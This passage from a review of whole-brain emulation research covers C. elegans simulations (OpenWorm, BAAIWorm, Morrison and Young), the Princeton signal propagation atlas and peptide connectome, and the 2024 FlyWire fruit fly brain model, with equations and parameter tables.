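The best-documented result from c302 is a circuit for crawling forwards, published by Gleeson and colleagues in 2018. It contains the two AVB neurons, which stay active while a worm moves forwards, 18 motor neurons that excite muscles and 19 that inhibit them. The circuit produced waves of contraction that alternated between back and belly and travelled from head to tail, as in a crawling worm. But the researchers supplied the rhythm themselves, by injecting regular pulses of current into the first motor neuron on each side and stimulating the head muscles directly. They also added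 excitatory links between neighbouring motor neurons to make up for the model's lack of a sense of stretch. The result shows that a network with roughly the right wiring can pass a wave along the body, but it doesn't explain where the rhythm comes from in a living worm.

### OpenWorm in 2026

In a February roadmap, OpenWorm (2026) reported that its software could simulate 302 identical neurons driving 95 muscles and a particle body, in runs of 15 milliseconds. It also stated that the simulated worm's speed, body curvature and wave frequency were within 15% of those measured in real worms.

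A run of 15 milliseconds cannot support that statement. Even a swimming worm, which bends faster than a crawling one, takes about half a second to complete a wave. The standard neuron's leak current and capacitance give it a time constant of 200 milliseconds, so its voltage barely responds to inputs in such a short run. Longer runs are possible, and the project has released a movie covering five seconds of simulated time. But the same roadmap describes the toolbox for comparing simulated with real movement as broken, and lists the script for making the comparison as missing. The 15% figure is better read as a target until someone can rerun the comparison.

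OpenWorm's download page says the whole virtual worm is not available yet. WormSim, an earlier public version, was closer to a movie of stored results than a live simulation, according to *OpenWorm*, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's report of a talk by Larson. The project also plans to build a robot that forages like a worm, but OpenWorm's *Projects Overview* lists this among its less active efforts. A robot would be a poor test of the nervous-system model, since its motors and frame have little in common with a soft body that moves by bending.

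The roadmap scheduled automatic testing for June 2026, 128 distinct classes of neuron for September, a sense of touch and the effects of neuropeptides for December, and working models of the feeding organ, gut and egg-laying system for June 2027. A model of all 959 body cells would follow, with no date set. To make the neuron classes distinct, the planners want to estimate each class's ion channels from its gene activity, after calibrating the method on about 20 neurons with electrode recordings. They describe this as the riskiest scientific step.

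The planned checks are stricter than any the project has used before. OpenWorm's *DD010* (2026) would require every change to the code to pass tests on single cells, network activity, locomotion and perturbations, though none of these tests covers learning. For the network test, the software would calculate how strongly each pair of neurons is correlated, both in the simulation and in recordings from real worms, and then correlate the two sets of results. A model would pass with a correlation above 0.5, and so account for more than a quarter of the variation between pairs. The roadmap's example of success for the September stage is an increase from 0.30 to 0.36, which would still be below that threshold.

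The plan depends on people the project did not have. The planners estimated that the five tasks in its first phase would take a total of 133 hours, a little over three weeks of full-time work, but no named person was assigned to any of them. OpenWorm says that it has "not enough hands" and that two critical posts, for integrating the software and for validation, are vacant. The project also has little money. In May 2026 John White, who had mapped the worm's wiring, gave it his share of the Wiley Prize in Biomedical Sciences. Larson (2026), in *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm*, called this the largest single gift in the project's history. It will pay for an update to an online anatomy browser and for students' travel to conferences.

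There has been more progress on tools. OpenWorm has built a library that gives access to many versions of the connectome, any of which c302 can use. It is also testing whether customised language models can help check worm models against the literature. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (October 2026) presents a worm simulation run on a chip designed to work like neurons. The simulation uses NeuroML, the format in which c302 describes its networks. The chip may make simulations cheaper to run, but it supplies none of the missing biological values.

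### Closing the loop from brain to body and back

A European project, Si elegans, set out in 2013 to build the loop that OpenWorm lacked, with a virtual body sending signals back to the neurons. It used 329 reconfigurable chips, one for each of the 302 neurons and 27 for the muscles. The designers first wanted every neuron to signal with light, projected through a mask onto the chips of the neurons it connected to. Cost and complexity restricted the optical version to the 20 neurons of the feeding organ, and the others communicated through an ordinary computer network. The chips could run a different model for each neuron, but Petrushin and colleagues, who worked on the project, acknowledged that the field lacked the electrical and biochemical data to fill in such models.

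In 2024, Zhao and colleagues at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University presented BAAIWorm, a closed-loop simulation of the worm's nervous system, body and surroundings. It has 136 neurons, each with a realistic shape divided into compartments, and 14 types of ion channel. The researchers checked five of the neurons against electrode recordings. They fitted the synapse strengths so that correlations between the simulated neurons resembled those in imaging of real worms. The network controls 96 muscles on a soft body in a simulated liquid, and the body's position determines what the sensory neurons detect. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such models, reports that the virtual worm reproduced the zigzag path that real worms take towards an attractive chemical.

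BAAIWorm has far more biological detail than c302's standard version, and unlike OpenWorm's worm it can respond to its surroundings. But much of that detail rests on limited evidence. Five cells, less than 4% of the neurons in the model, supplied the channel properties for all the others, which were matched to them by functional group. OpenWorm's planners object that two neurons in the same group may have different channels. Fitting the synapses to correlations is also a weakness, because a correlation between two neurons does not show which one influences the other, or whether a third drives both.

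BAAIWorm also does very little of what a worm does. In *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, a 2025 essay, a researcher who studied worms as a graduate student complains that the model leaves out more than half of the neurons, can only zigzag forwards and does not learn. Morrison and Young (2025) point out in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* that real worms keep switching between forward and backward movement at irregular intervals, while BAAIWorm does not. Several earlier network models settled into a repeating cycle, which is also unlike the animal.

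### Models that learn from recordings

Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of artificial neural network, without any biophysics, to predict the next step of a worm's neural activity from the previous steps. They pooled calcium recordings from 284 worms, some moving freely, some held still, some asleep and some under optogenetic stimulation, and put them on a common scale and time step. They trained each network on the first half of a recording and tested it on the second half. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best networks could continue the activity for 20 to 30 steps of about 0.7 seconds each, or roughly 20 seconds at most. Recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier input, did best.

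Accuracy improved as the training data grew. If that trend continues, a network would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms to predict 180 steps, about two minutes. At 16 minutes per recording, as in the data of Atanas and colleagues, that would take 2,240 hours of imaging. A well-equipped group of laboratories could manage it, but this is 30 times as much data as anyone has tried, and the trend may level off well before that. Typical recordings also miss about half of the worm's neurons. The networks receive no information about what the worm senses or does, and recording more worms would not provide it.

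Predicting the second half of a recording is also easier than predicting activity under new conditions, since the worm and its surroundings are the same in both halves. *CalM* (2026) extends the approach with a general-purpose model for forecasting neural activity. Its main data set contains 273,770 neurons recorded from eight mice, and its developers also tested the model on the recordings of Atanas and colleagues. Those cover about 9,000 neurons, counting the same cells again in each worm, so worm data are still scarce for this kind of model.

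Morrison and Young combined recordings with the connectome, in a model of the neurons that decide whether the worm goes forwards or backwards. They simulated only 15 neurons: five that promote forward movement, eight that promote reversal, and two that connect strongly to both groups. Another 137 neurons send signals to these 15. Morrison and Young did not simulate them. Instead they took 112 of them from the recordings and replayed their activity as input. The activity $x_i$ of each simulated neuron follows

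$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -2(x_i + 0.8)(x_i - 0.1)(x_i - 1) + d_i + \beta \sum_j G_{ij}(x_j - x_i) + \sum_j S_{ij}\max(0, x_j)$$

The first term gives an isolated neuron two stable states, at −0.8 and 1, with the dividing line at 0.1. The term's shape comes from electrode recordings of worm neurons. The constant $d_i$ makes one state more stable than the other. The gap-junction strengths $G_{ij}$ come from the connectome. $S_{ij}$, the strength of the synapse from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, is set to zero wherever the connectome shows no synapse. Morrison and Young estimated the other synaptic strengths, including their signs, by regression on each of 22 recordings and averaged the results.

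Averaging the 22 sets worked here, although Golowasch and colleagues had found with a single neuron that averaging can ruin a model. This may be partly because linear regression normally gives one best answer for each recording, so the sets were less likely to belong to quite different solutions. The simulated neurons switched between forward and reverse at irregular times, much as they did in the worm whose recording supplied the input. In both, the average stay in each state lasted between 12 and 20 seconds. When Morrison and Young removed the synapses from the model, the forward neurons stayed in step but no longer switched clearly. Removing the gap junctions left the neurons switching strongly but out of step.

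Matching the statistics of switching is not hard. Earlier researchers did it with a model that has no wiring and jumps between states at random, with fixed probabilities. Matching the times of individual switches is more impressive, but the replayed input probably helps a good deal. In a real worm, the 15 neurons send signals back to many of the 112, so the recorded activity of the 112 is likely to contain traces of which way the worm was already going. Generating that activity from the worm's surroundings would be much harder.

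The model's most informative results come from perturbations, because Morrison and Young could compare some of them with experiments they had not used for fitting. Disconnecting the two RIB neurons cut the time spent in the forward state from 46% to 23% and raised the time spent paused from 13% to 44%. This is broadly consistent with real worms, which move more slowly when RIB is killed. Killing the AIB neurons in real worms lengthens forward runs and makes reversals less frequent, but disconnecting them in the model reproduced only the first effect. Simulating a burst of heat made reversals more likely, but the effect stopped as soon as the stimulus did, whereas in real worms it persists.

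### Scores on the four tests

None of the models passes all four tests for a working simulation, and nobody has shown any of them learning as a worm does. The table omits the 1990s plans and Nemaload because they never produced a complete model to score.

| Model | One behaviour | Effects of perturbations | Activity in new conditions | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niebur and Erdős, 1991 | Crawling | No | No | No |
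| Hiroshima worm, 2004–2005 | Retreat from touch, after fitting to it | Movement resembling some mutants | No | No |
| OpenWorm | Crawling wave, with the rhythm supplied | Planned | Planned | No |
| BAAIWorm, 2024 | Zigzag approach to a chemical | Not shown against experiments | Not shown | No |
| Simeon and colleagues, 2024 | No body or behaviour | No | Up to 20 seconds, in familiar conditions | No |
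| Morrison and Young, 2025 | Switching direction, with recorded input | Some matches, some failures | Only with 112 neurons replayed | No |

Models with more biological detail do not always score higher. Morrison and Young's model has 15 simple neurons and no body, yet it has the best record on perturbations, mainly because they compared it with several experiments. BAAIWorm might do as well or better if someone ran the same comparisons.

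### Why it has taken so long

Participants usually blame missing data first. Dalrymple thought a modeller would need thousands of perturbations, with a record of how the rest of the network responded to each. Skuhersky writes in Asterisk that when the projects of the early 2010s began, experimenters could measure a neuron's electrical properties only by attaching an electrode to it, and could manage about three neurons at a time. He thinks OpenWorm has made little progress towards a scientific whole-brain simulation over the past decade because the data did not exist.

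The timing supports them. Biologists first used optogenetics in the worm in 2005, and a team from MIT first imaged the activity of all its neurons at once in 2014. Keeping track of neurons in a moving, bending animal was still difficult in 2017. A method for identifying nearly every neuron by colour came in 2021, and the recordings that Morrison and Young used came in 2023. Their model followed within about two years. They still had to leave out the PVC neurons, which a worm needs to escape a touch on the tail, because those neurons did not appear in the recordings.

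A lack of data cannot fully explain OpenWorm's slow progress. In 2019 Nicoletti and colleagues published detailed models of two worm neurons based on their measured currents, and OpenWorm converted them to its own format. Seven years later, its standard simulation still gave all 302 neurons the same muscle-derived channels. The signal measurements published in 2023 were also available, but in February 2026 OpenWorm was still only planning to compare c302 with them. These delays seem to come more from a shortage of labour. In 2015 Larson estimated that the project was 20 to 30 percent of the way to where it needed to be, and the work since then has depended mostly on volunteers and a few small grants.

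Money might have helped Nemaload more directly. *Whole Brain Emulation* quotes Dalrymple as later writing that he would not have had to cancel the project when he did if he had started with $1 million. According to someone who heard him speak at a workshop in 2020, he thought the necessary technology could be built but nobody was interested enough to pay for it. Dalrymple was describing his own project, however, and the tools of 2012 might have been inadequate even with more money. Funding cannot replace data, as illustrated by the Human Brain Project, which received about €1 billion from the European Union to simulate the human brain and did not do so. But that project was vastly larger in scope, so its failure is little evidence of what $1 million would have achieved for a worm.

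Zanichelli and colleagues argue that organisation is also a problem, because the work requires breeding worms, building microscopes, identifying neurons, analysing recordings and fitting the model, and academic groups usually do only one or two of these. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation for any species. BAAIWorm gives some idea of what a better-staffed group can do with existing data. Its developers linked the simulated brain and body in a feedback loop, which OpenWorm had been planning for years, but they could check only five kinds of cell against electrode recordings. More labour would probably have produced a better worm model by now, though not a complete one.

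*The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, by a worm researcher, suggests that the projects make a more basic mistake by treating a nervous system as a circuit when it may not work like one. Morrison and Young's results give this some support. Stimulating forward neurons in their model always inhibited the reversal neurons, whereas in real worms it excited some and inhibited others. Morrison and Young think the most likely reason is that signals in the worms also travelled through neurons outside the modelled group of 15, which a larger circuit model could include. They also mention extrasynaptic signalling, which no wiring diagram would show.

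## How well the worm's wiring predicts the signals measured in living worms

The most direct way to test whether signals follow the wiring is to activate one neuron and see which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton University did this for most pairs of neurons in the worm's head (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They found that a simulation built from the wiring predicted the responses badly, partly because some signals bypassed the wiring. A year later, members of the same laboratory fitted a different model to the same measurements. Using only connections in the wiring diagram, this model predicted the responses almost as well as their variability allowed. How useful a connectome is to a modeller depends largely on why these two results differ.

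### Activating one neuron at a time

To activate neurons with light and image them, the group used a strain in which every neuron makes a calcium indicator, coloured markers that identify the cell, and proteins that activate the neuron under purple light. The activating proteins harm young worms, so the researchers used a drug-triggered genetic switch to keep the neurons from making them until later in development.

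They immobilised each worm with a second drug and plastic beads. Every 30 seconds, software picked a neuron, mostly at random, and a laser stimulated it for up to half a second. The laser spot was about the size of one neuron, and most of the target's close neighbours did not respond. Meanwhile, a microscope imaged the whole head twice a second. The group recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each and measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, counting each direction separately, which is 66% of the possible pairs in the head. They observed each of these pairs between 1 and 59 times.

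Worm neurons are also active on their own. To tell responses from this background activity, the group compared the second neuron's activity in each pair after the stimulus with its activity in recordings without any stimulation. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the difference was reliable enough to call the pair functionally connected, with about one false alarm in twenty. A separate test identified functionally non-connected pairs, in which any response was reliably close to zero. Many pairs passed neither test, sometimes despite obvious responses in single trials, so 1,310 is a minimum.

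A functional connection in the atlas is one neuron's total effect on another by every route, including through chains of other neurons and extrasynaptic signals. About 11% of these connections were inhibitory, compared with an earlier estimate of about 20% of synaptic contacts. The group probably missed some inhibition, because a quiet neuron has little activity to suppress.

### Turning the wiring into predictions

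In some comparisons, the wiring helped predict the signals. Neurons were more likely to be functionally connected if a synapse or gap junction joined them directly, and the likelihood fell as the shortest route through the wiring grew longer. The average route between functionally connected neurons was 2.1 connections long. However, a large fraction of directly wired pairs were functionally non-connected. Some of those connections may be too weak to matter, since Randi and colleagues counted two neurons as wired if any one of four mapped worms had a single contact between them.

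The atlas measures the combined effect of all routes between two neurons, but contact counts cover only the direct route, so the group simulated the worm's network to make a fair comparison. They set the strength of each connection from the average number of contacts in the four mapped worms, and its sign from the genes active in the sending and receiving cells, treating doubtful cases as excitatory. They used values common in worm modelling for the other parameters, such as time constants. They then injected current into one model neuron at a time and recorded the peak voltage change in each of the others.

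The atlas contains changes in brightness, not voltages, so the group multiplied every predicted voltage change $x_n$ by a single factor $m$, chosen to fit the measured responses $y_n$ as closely as possible. They scored the match as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (y_n - m x_n)^2}{\sum_n (y_n - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average measured response. A perfect prediction scores 1. Ignoring the simulation and predicting the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, so its errors were larger than those of someone who simply guessed the average each time.

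A negative score is possible because the formula has no constant term to shift all the predictions up or down. Suppose the simulation predicts 0, 1 and 2 for three pairs and the measured responses are 10, 11 and 12. The simulation has the order and spacing exactly right, but the best value of $m$ is 7, which gives predictions of 0, 7 and 14 and an $R^2$ of −59. The low score therefore means that the simulation was useless for predicting the size of responses across the whole atlas. The wiring was still informative, because pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response did respond more strongly than the others, by a margin far too reliable to be chance.

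The poor agreement might have come from the strengths and signs used for the connections, which the wiring diagram does not give. The group had a computer choose new ones to match the measurements, without adding any connection absent from the diagram. Agreement improved but remained poor. The group concluded that the neurons might also be signalling in ways the diagram does not include.

### Worms that cannot release peptides normally

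Neurons store neuropeptides in dense-core vesicles, small packets that can release their contents away from synapses. They also use these vesicles to store monoamines, transmitters such as dopamine and serotonin. Neurons need a protein called UNC-31 to release the vesicles' contents. The group deleted most of the *unc-31* gene from their strain and repeated the experiment on 18 worms. The deletion should have left most signaling through gap junctions and ordinary synapses intact.

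Many functional connections persisted in the mutants, but a smaller proportion of pairs passed the test. Part of that drop may be due to the smaller number of worms, since a pair with fewer observations is less likely to reach the threshold. The mutants' responses also agreed better with the wiring, as expected if the deletion had removed signals that bypass it. But agreement was still poor, so these signals cannot be the only problem. Wrong values in the simulation would affect both strains, as would any extrasynaptic signalling that does not depend on UNC-31.

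The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. In normal worms, stimulating RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, for which the simulation predicted no response. The responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. No synapse links RID directly to any of these cells, and the shortest indirect routes rely on single contacts that appear in only one of the four mapped worms. All three types make receptors for peptides that RID produces.

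The group then searched the whole atlas for pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms and functionally non-connected in mutants. Fifty-three pairs qualified, about 4% of the number of functional connections in normal worms. This search is more convincing than the overall drop because it required good evidence of no response in the mutants. However, it would miss neurons that communicate by both a synapse and a peptide, since they would stay functionally connected in the mutants, and many pairs had too few observations to pass either test.

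Peptides can also change the sign of a connection that the diagram does show. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD releases glutamate that should inhibit its partner AIY. In living worms, AFD excites AIY because it also releases a peptide.

### The peptide network

By the time the atlas came out, other groups were mapping where peptide signals could go. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) had charted the likely monoamine links and some of the peptide links in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, and found them mostly outside the synaptic wiring. In 2023 Beets and colleagues published a much larger screen of which worm peptides act on which receptors. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, combined biochemical results of this kind with anatomy and data on which genes are active in each neuron to draft a map of the whole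 peptide network. The map links two neurons if one makes a peptide and the other makes a matching receptor. Several of the network's hubs are neurons that biologists have hardly studied.

The peptide network is very dense. *Thermodynamic connectivity reveals functional specialization and multiplex organization of extrasynaptic signaling* (Sunil, Benali and Moutuou, 2026) reports 54,035 directed links among the 302 neurons, about 59% of all possible links, compared with 3,565 chemical connections in the 2019 wiring map. But a peptide link only shows that a signal is possible. The sender may seldom release the peptide, too little of it may reach the receiver, or its effect may be a slow change in excitability that a 30-second recording would miss.

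If peptides linked the same neurons as synapses do, a modeller could perhaps ignore the peptide links and adjust the synaptic strengths to compensate. To test how closely the two networks match, Sunil and colleagues gave every pair of neurons a wiring score based on all the routes between them, with each extra synapse cutting a route's weight about 160-fold. They compared these scores with those in random networks where each neuron kept its number of connections but not its partners. Judging by their figures, a peptide link exists for 66% of the pairs whose score stood out from the random networks and 60% of those whose score did not. The detailed pattern of wiring is therefore a very poor guide to where peptides can act.

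Another 6,759 peptide links join neurons with no synaptic route between them. The neurons with the most of these links include CANL, CANR and M4, the only three neurons a worm cannot live without. All three have few synapses, so they would have almost no effect in a simulation based on the wiring diagram.

In the 53 pairs from the *unc-31* search, the signals rose about as quickly as those between other neurons, sometimes in less than a second, although biologists usually think of peptides as slow. Randi and colleagues propose that peptides in these pairs do the job of an ordinary transmitter. They suggest that this may work best in a very small animal, because a peptide takes longer to diffuse across a larger brain. Mammalian neurons use peptides widely, but omitting the fast peptide signals may harm a model of a mammal less than a model of the worm.

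### Predicting spontaneous activity

A map of responses to a laser is of most use to a modeller if it also helps to explain what neurons do when nobody stimulates them. To test this, Randi and colleagues described each functional connection by a kernel, a function $k_{ij}$ that converts the activity of neuron $j$ into the response of neuron $i$:

$$\Delta F_i(t) = \int_0^\infty k_{ij}(\tau)\,\Delta F_j(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

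Here $\Delta F$ is the change in a neuron's brightness, and $k_{ij}(\tau)$ is the effect that activity in $j$ has on $i$ after a delay $\tau$. The kernels come directly from the recordings, so a simulation that uses them needs no assumptions about synapses or ion channels. The group activated chosen neurons in this simulation, calculated the responses of the others, and predicted how strongly each pair would be correlated. They compared the results with recordings from immobilised worms that lacked the light-activated proteins.

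Raw synapse counts predicted the measured correlations poorly, as two earlier studies had also found. The simulation built from the wiring did better but was still fairly poor. The kernels did best, helped by the selection of which neurons to drive. They performed much better when the group drove only the six neurons that gave the best match. The group tried the same selection with the wiring simulation, but the simulation did best with every neuron driven. Correlations are also easier to predict than activity from moment to moment, so this result falls well short of predicting what a worm's neurons will do next.

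### What the wiring gets right

The wiring diagram has been more useful to biologists who study worm behaviour than these results might suggest. Chalfie told Scientific American that it had been "absolutely critical" to his work on the touch response. Shawn Xu of the University of Michigan said that nearly every study of the worm's neurons and behaviour had benefited from it. Bargmann credited it with much of what biologists know about the worm's "rapid behaviors". The word "rapid" matters because a fast reflex passes through few neurons and leaves little time for slower chemical signals. Bargmann also opposed a crash programme to map larger brains, saying biologists were "not quite good enough" at reading such maps.

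The diagram can also help predict activity across the whole brain if one looks beyond direct connections. Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, cite imaging work in which hub neurons and other broad features of the wiring were strongly associated with correlations between neurons' activity. Inhibiting several of those hubs disrupted the correlations.

The strongest evidence for the wiring comes from the second model of the atlas data. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, used a linear model with random noise. In simplified form, it is

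$$x_{t+1} = W x_t + u_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $x_t$ lists the activity of every neuron at time $t$, $u_t$ is the stimulation and $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise. The entry $W_{ij}$, the effect of neuron $j$ on neuron $i$, can differ from zero only where the connectome has a synapse. Neurons without a synapse between them can still affect each other in this model. After two time steps, the effect of $j$ on $i$ is

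$$(W^2)_{ij} = \sum_k W_{ik} W_{kj}$$

which adds up every route through a single intermediate neuron $k$. Later steps add longer routes.

Creamer and colleagues fitted the model to recordings from some of the stimulated worms and tested it on others. It predicted the responses of individual neurons 92% as well as one set of measurements predicted another, including many responses between neurons with no direct connection. It also predicted the activity of neurons withheld from it, based on the activity of the rest. When the researchers scrambled the wiring but kept the same number of connections, the model performed much worse. Allowing connections beyond those in the diagram did not improve its predictions.

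### Why the two fits disagree

Randi and colleagues had also fitted the strengths and signs of existing connections, yet got a poor match. The two groups used different measures of fit, which probably explains part of the difference. An $R^2$ of 1 would have required the first model to match every measured response, including those from pairs observed only once or twice, which contain noise that no model can predict. The 92% figure allows for noise because it divides the model's correlation with the worms' responses by the correlation between the worms themselves. If the responses in two groups of worms had a correlation of 0.6, for example, a model could score 92% with a correlation of only 0.55, and could still make large errors for any one worm.

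The researchers adjusted only the connections in the first model, keeping its borrowed time constants and other biophysical assumptions fixed. The second model had none of these assumptions, which could be wrong, and the researchers fitted it directly to the recorded activity.

In The Transmitter's 2025 news report *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Leifer concluded that "most signaling is happening along the wires". That is a reasonable reading of the second model, but it does not show that peptides are unimportant. Because the nerve ring is so heavily cross-connected, a fitted model could reproduce a peptide signal by strengthening an indirect route through the wiring. It would then give the right response for the wrong reason and make wrong predictions for *unc-31* mutants, so testing it on those worms would help settle the question. Creamer told The Transmitter that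 extrasynaptic signals may be very important for particular connections, and that variation between animals could hide some of their contribution. Hannes Buelow of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine similarly said that researchers cannot tell where the model's causal effects come from. He suggested checking it on a well-understood part of the network, such as the sensory system.

The second model comes closer than any in the previous section to passing the test of predicting perturbations. It was tested on new worms, but it has not fully passed. Neurons were stimulated mostly at random, so the fitting data from other worms probably already included responses to stimulation of many of the same neurons. A harder test would be to predict the effect of stimulating a neuron that was never stimulated in the fitting data.

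For modellers, the wiring diagram mainly reduces the number of connection strengths they have to estimate. The 188 neurons in the head could form 35,156 directed connections, and the diagram narrows these to about 3,250. The scrambled-wiring result shows that the remaining connections are largely the right ones. The strengths came from experiments on living worms. Without such experiments, a team with a connectome would have a simulation like the one Randi and colleagues had before fitting, which did worse than guessing the average.

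### Comparing the overall organisation

Even if the wiring fails to predict individual responses, it might still show which neurons work together. Emmons (2024) divided the whole animal's wiring into 10 communities that roughly match categories of behaviour. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, 2024) applied a similar method to the wiring of the head and, separately, to the functional connections in the atlas. They found 20 groups of neurons in the wiring and six in the atlas, and the two sets mostly did not match.

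The pharynx was an exception. One group in the atlas consisted almost entirely of pharyngeal neurons, and 93% of its members also belonged to the pharyngeal group in the wiring. But the pharynx exchanged far more signals with the rest of the head than expected from its two synaptic links. Only AVEL and AVER, a pair of neurons involved in crawling backwards, belonged to the most highly interconnected set of neurons in both the wiring and the atlas. Across all neurons, the correlation between a neuron's number of partners in the wiring and its number in the atlas was only 0.22.

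These differences do not contradict the model of Creamer and colleagues. The atlas records total effects, so its groups and hubs could differ from those of the wiring even if every signal travelled along a wire. Uneven sampling also distorts the comparison. The more often the experimenters had observed a neuron, the more partners they found for it, with a correlation of 0.71. Dvali and colleagues checked that this could not account for the hubs, but it must add some noise to the rest of the comparison. They also treated every connection as either present or absent, so a single contact counted as much as twenty.

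In a simulation built from the 2011 wiring map, Sar and colleagues found that the circuits for crawling forwards and backwards fell largely into separate functional groups, while the circuits for smell and touch were spread across several. Gap junctions influenced the grouping most. In the atlas, by contrast, nearly all the main interneurons for locomotion share a group with the sensory neurons for smell. The two studies cover different sets of neurons, which may explain some of the disagreement. But the simulation's groups are based on simulated voltages, so they show more about what the wiring could do under the model's assumptions than about what a living worm does.

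### Working backwards from activity to wiring

If activity followed the wiring closely, researchers should be able to infer the connections from recordings alone. Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, using 21 four-minute recordings of worms exposed to three sensory stimuli. Without using the wiring diagram, their method estimates how much a small change in one neuron's activity would alter another's a quarter of a second later, given the activity of all the rest.

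The researchers measured how often the method ranked a randomly chosen connected pair of neurons above a randomly chosen unconnected pair. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The method was right 58% of the time against the wiring diagram and 64% of the time against the atlas. Simple correlations did almost as well on the wiring diagram, at just under 58%. The method reached 83% on artificial data from a small network with known connections, so it can work, despite its low scores for real worms. Kinger and colleagues acknowledge that it reproduces neither map as a whole. For now, recordings made without stimulating individual neurons are a poor substitute for electron microscopy or for experiments like those behind the atlas.

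When the researchers varied the delay, the inferred links matched the synaptic wiring best at the shortest delays. As the delay increased, the match peaked next for the network of tyramine, a monoamine that triggers a fast escape response, then for those of dopamine and octopamine, and much later for that of serotonin. This order agrees with what biologists know about the receptors involved, although the method used no information about transmitters. A model that represents only fast synapses might therefore predict the first second of a response reasonably well and then become less accurate.

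### Limits of the atlas

The worms in the atlas were in poor condition even before the experimenters immobilised them. Those raised on the drug that switches on the light-activated proteins crawled at 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Immobilised worms also lack the sensory feedback that comes from bending and moving. A model could therefore match the atlas closely and still wrongly predict the signals in a worm that is searching for food.

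Calcium signals are slow, and the microscope took only two images a second. A signal can pass through several neurons in half a second, so the timing in the atlas usually cannot separate a direct effect from an indirect one. Randi and colleagues call a peptide signal fast if it takes less than about a second, which is still far slower than a typical synapse.

Averaging across worms may hide real connections. Many neuron pairs in the atlas responded on some trials and not on others, and the size, timing and even the sign of the response varied. If a neuron excites its partner in half of the worms and inhibits it in the other half, the average will be close to zero. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* (Toyoshima, Sato and colleagues, 2024) reports similar variation in 24 recordings of worms exposed to changing salt levels. Sensory neurons such as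 ASE responded fairly consistently, but neurons further along responded in some worms, did nothing in others, and sometimes responded in the opposite direction. A network model built from the data needed random noise to produce realistic activity. Some of this apparent noise may come from hunger, arousal or recent experience. Leifer has called repeating the stimulation in worms in a known internal state an exciting next step.

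The group also stimulated only one neuron at a time, so researchers cannot use the atlas to test whether a neuron's response to two inputs is the sum of its responses to each. Some neurons may respond only when two inputs arrive together, and an input that excites a resting neuron may do nothing to one that is already active. Creamer and colleagues' linear model excludes both possibilities because it always adds the responses to separate inputs.

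## The 2024 whole-fly-brain model and its tests

The simulation that Randi and colleagues built from the worm's wiring predicted responses worse than guessing the average. A cruder model of a much larger brain has done better. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 fruit fly neurons, gave them all the same settings and fitted only one parameter. Of the 164 predictions they compared with experiments on living flies, 91% were correct. Many of the 164 were predictions that nothing would happen, so the percentage is less impressive than it sounds.

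### How the model works

The neurons come from an early release of the FlyWire map. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with a voltage $v_i$ and a synaptic input $g_i$:

$$\tau_m \frac{dv_i}{dt} = V_{rest} - v_i + g_i, \qquad \tau_s \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -g_i$$

Without input, the voltage settles at $V_{rest}$. If it reaches the threshold, the neuron fires, its voltage and input reset, and for 2.2 milliseconds its voltage cannot change. When a neuron $j$ fires, every neuron $i$ that it synapses onto receives a jump in input 1.8 milliseconds later:

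$$g_i \leftarrow g_i + s_j\,A_{ji}\,W_{syn}$$

Here $A_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ in the connectome, and $s_j$ is +1 if $j$ is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory.

| Setting | Value for every neuron |
|---|---|
| Resting voltage, and voltage after a spike | −52 millivolts |
| Threshold | −45 millivolts |
| Membrane time constant, $\tau_m$ | 20 milliseconds |
| Decay time of synaptic input, $\tau_s$ | 5 milliseconds |
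| Strength of one synapse, $W_{syn}$ | 0.275 millivolts |

Shiu and colleagues took all of these values except $W_{syn}$ from earlier fly models and recordings. They chose $W_{syn}$ so that sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 spikes a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. They call $W_{syn}$ the model's single free parameter because it is the only one they fitted. The other values are assumptions for most cells, since they came from a few recorded neurons.

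The model classifies each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory using software predictions of the transmitter released at each synapse. A neuron is treated as inhibitory if more than half of its output sites appear to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. About 7% of the brain's neurons appear to release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, which often act slowly as neuromodulators, but the model treats these neurons as ordinary excitatory ones.

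The equations show how strong a connection has to be to matter. If one spike from neuron $j$ reaches a resting neuron through excitatory synapses, the voltage rises by

$$v_i(t) - V_{rest} = \frac{\tau_s}{\tau_m - \tau_s}\left(e^{-t/\tau_m} - e^{-t/\tau_s}\right) A_{ji} W_{syn}$$

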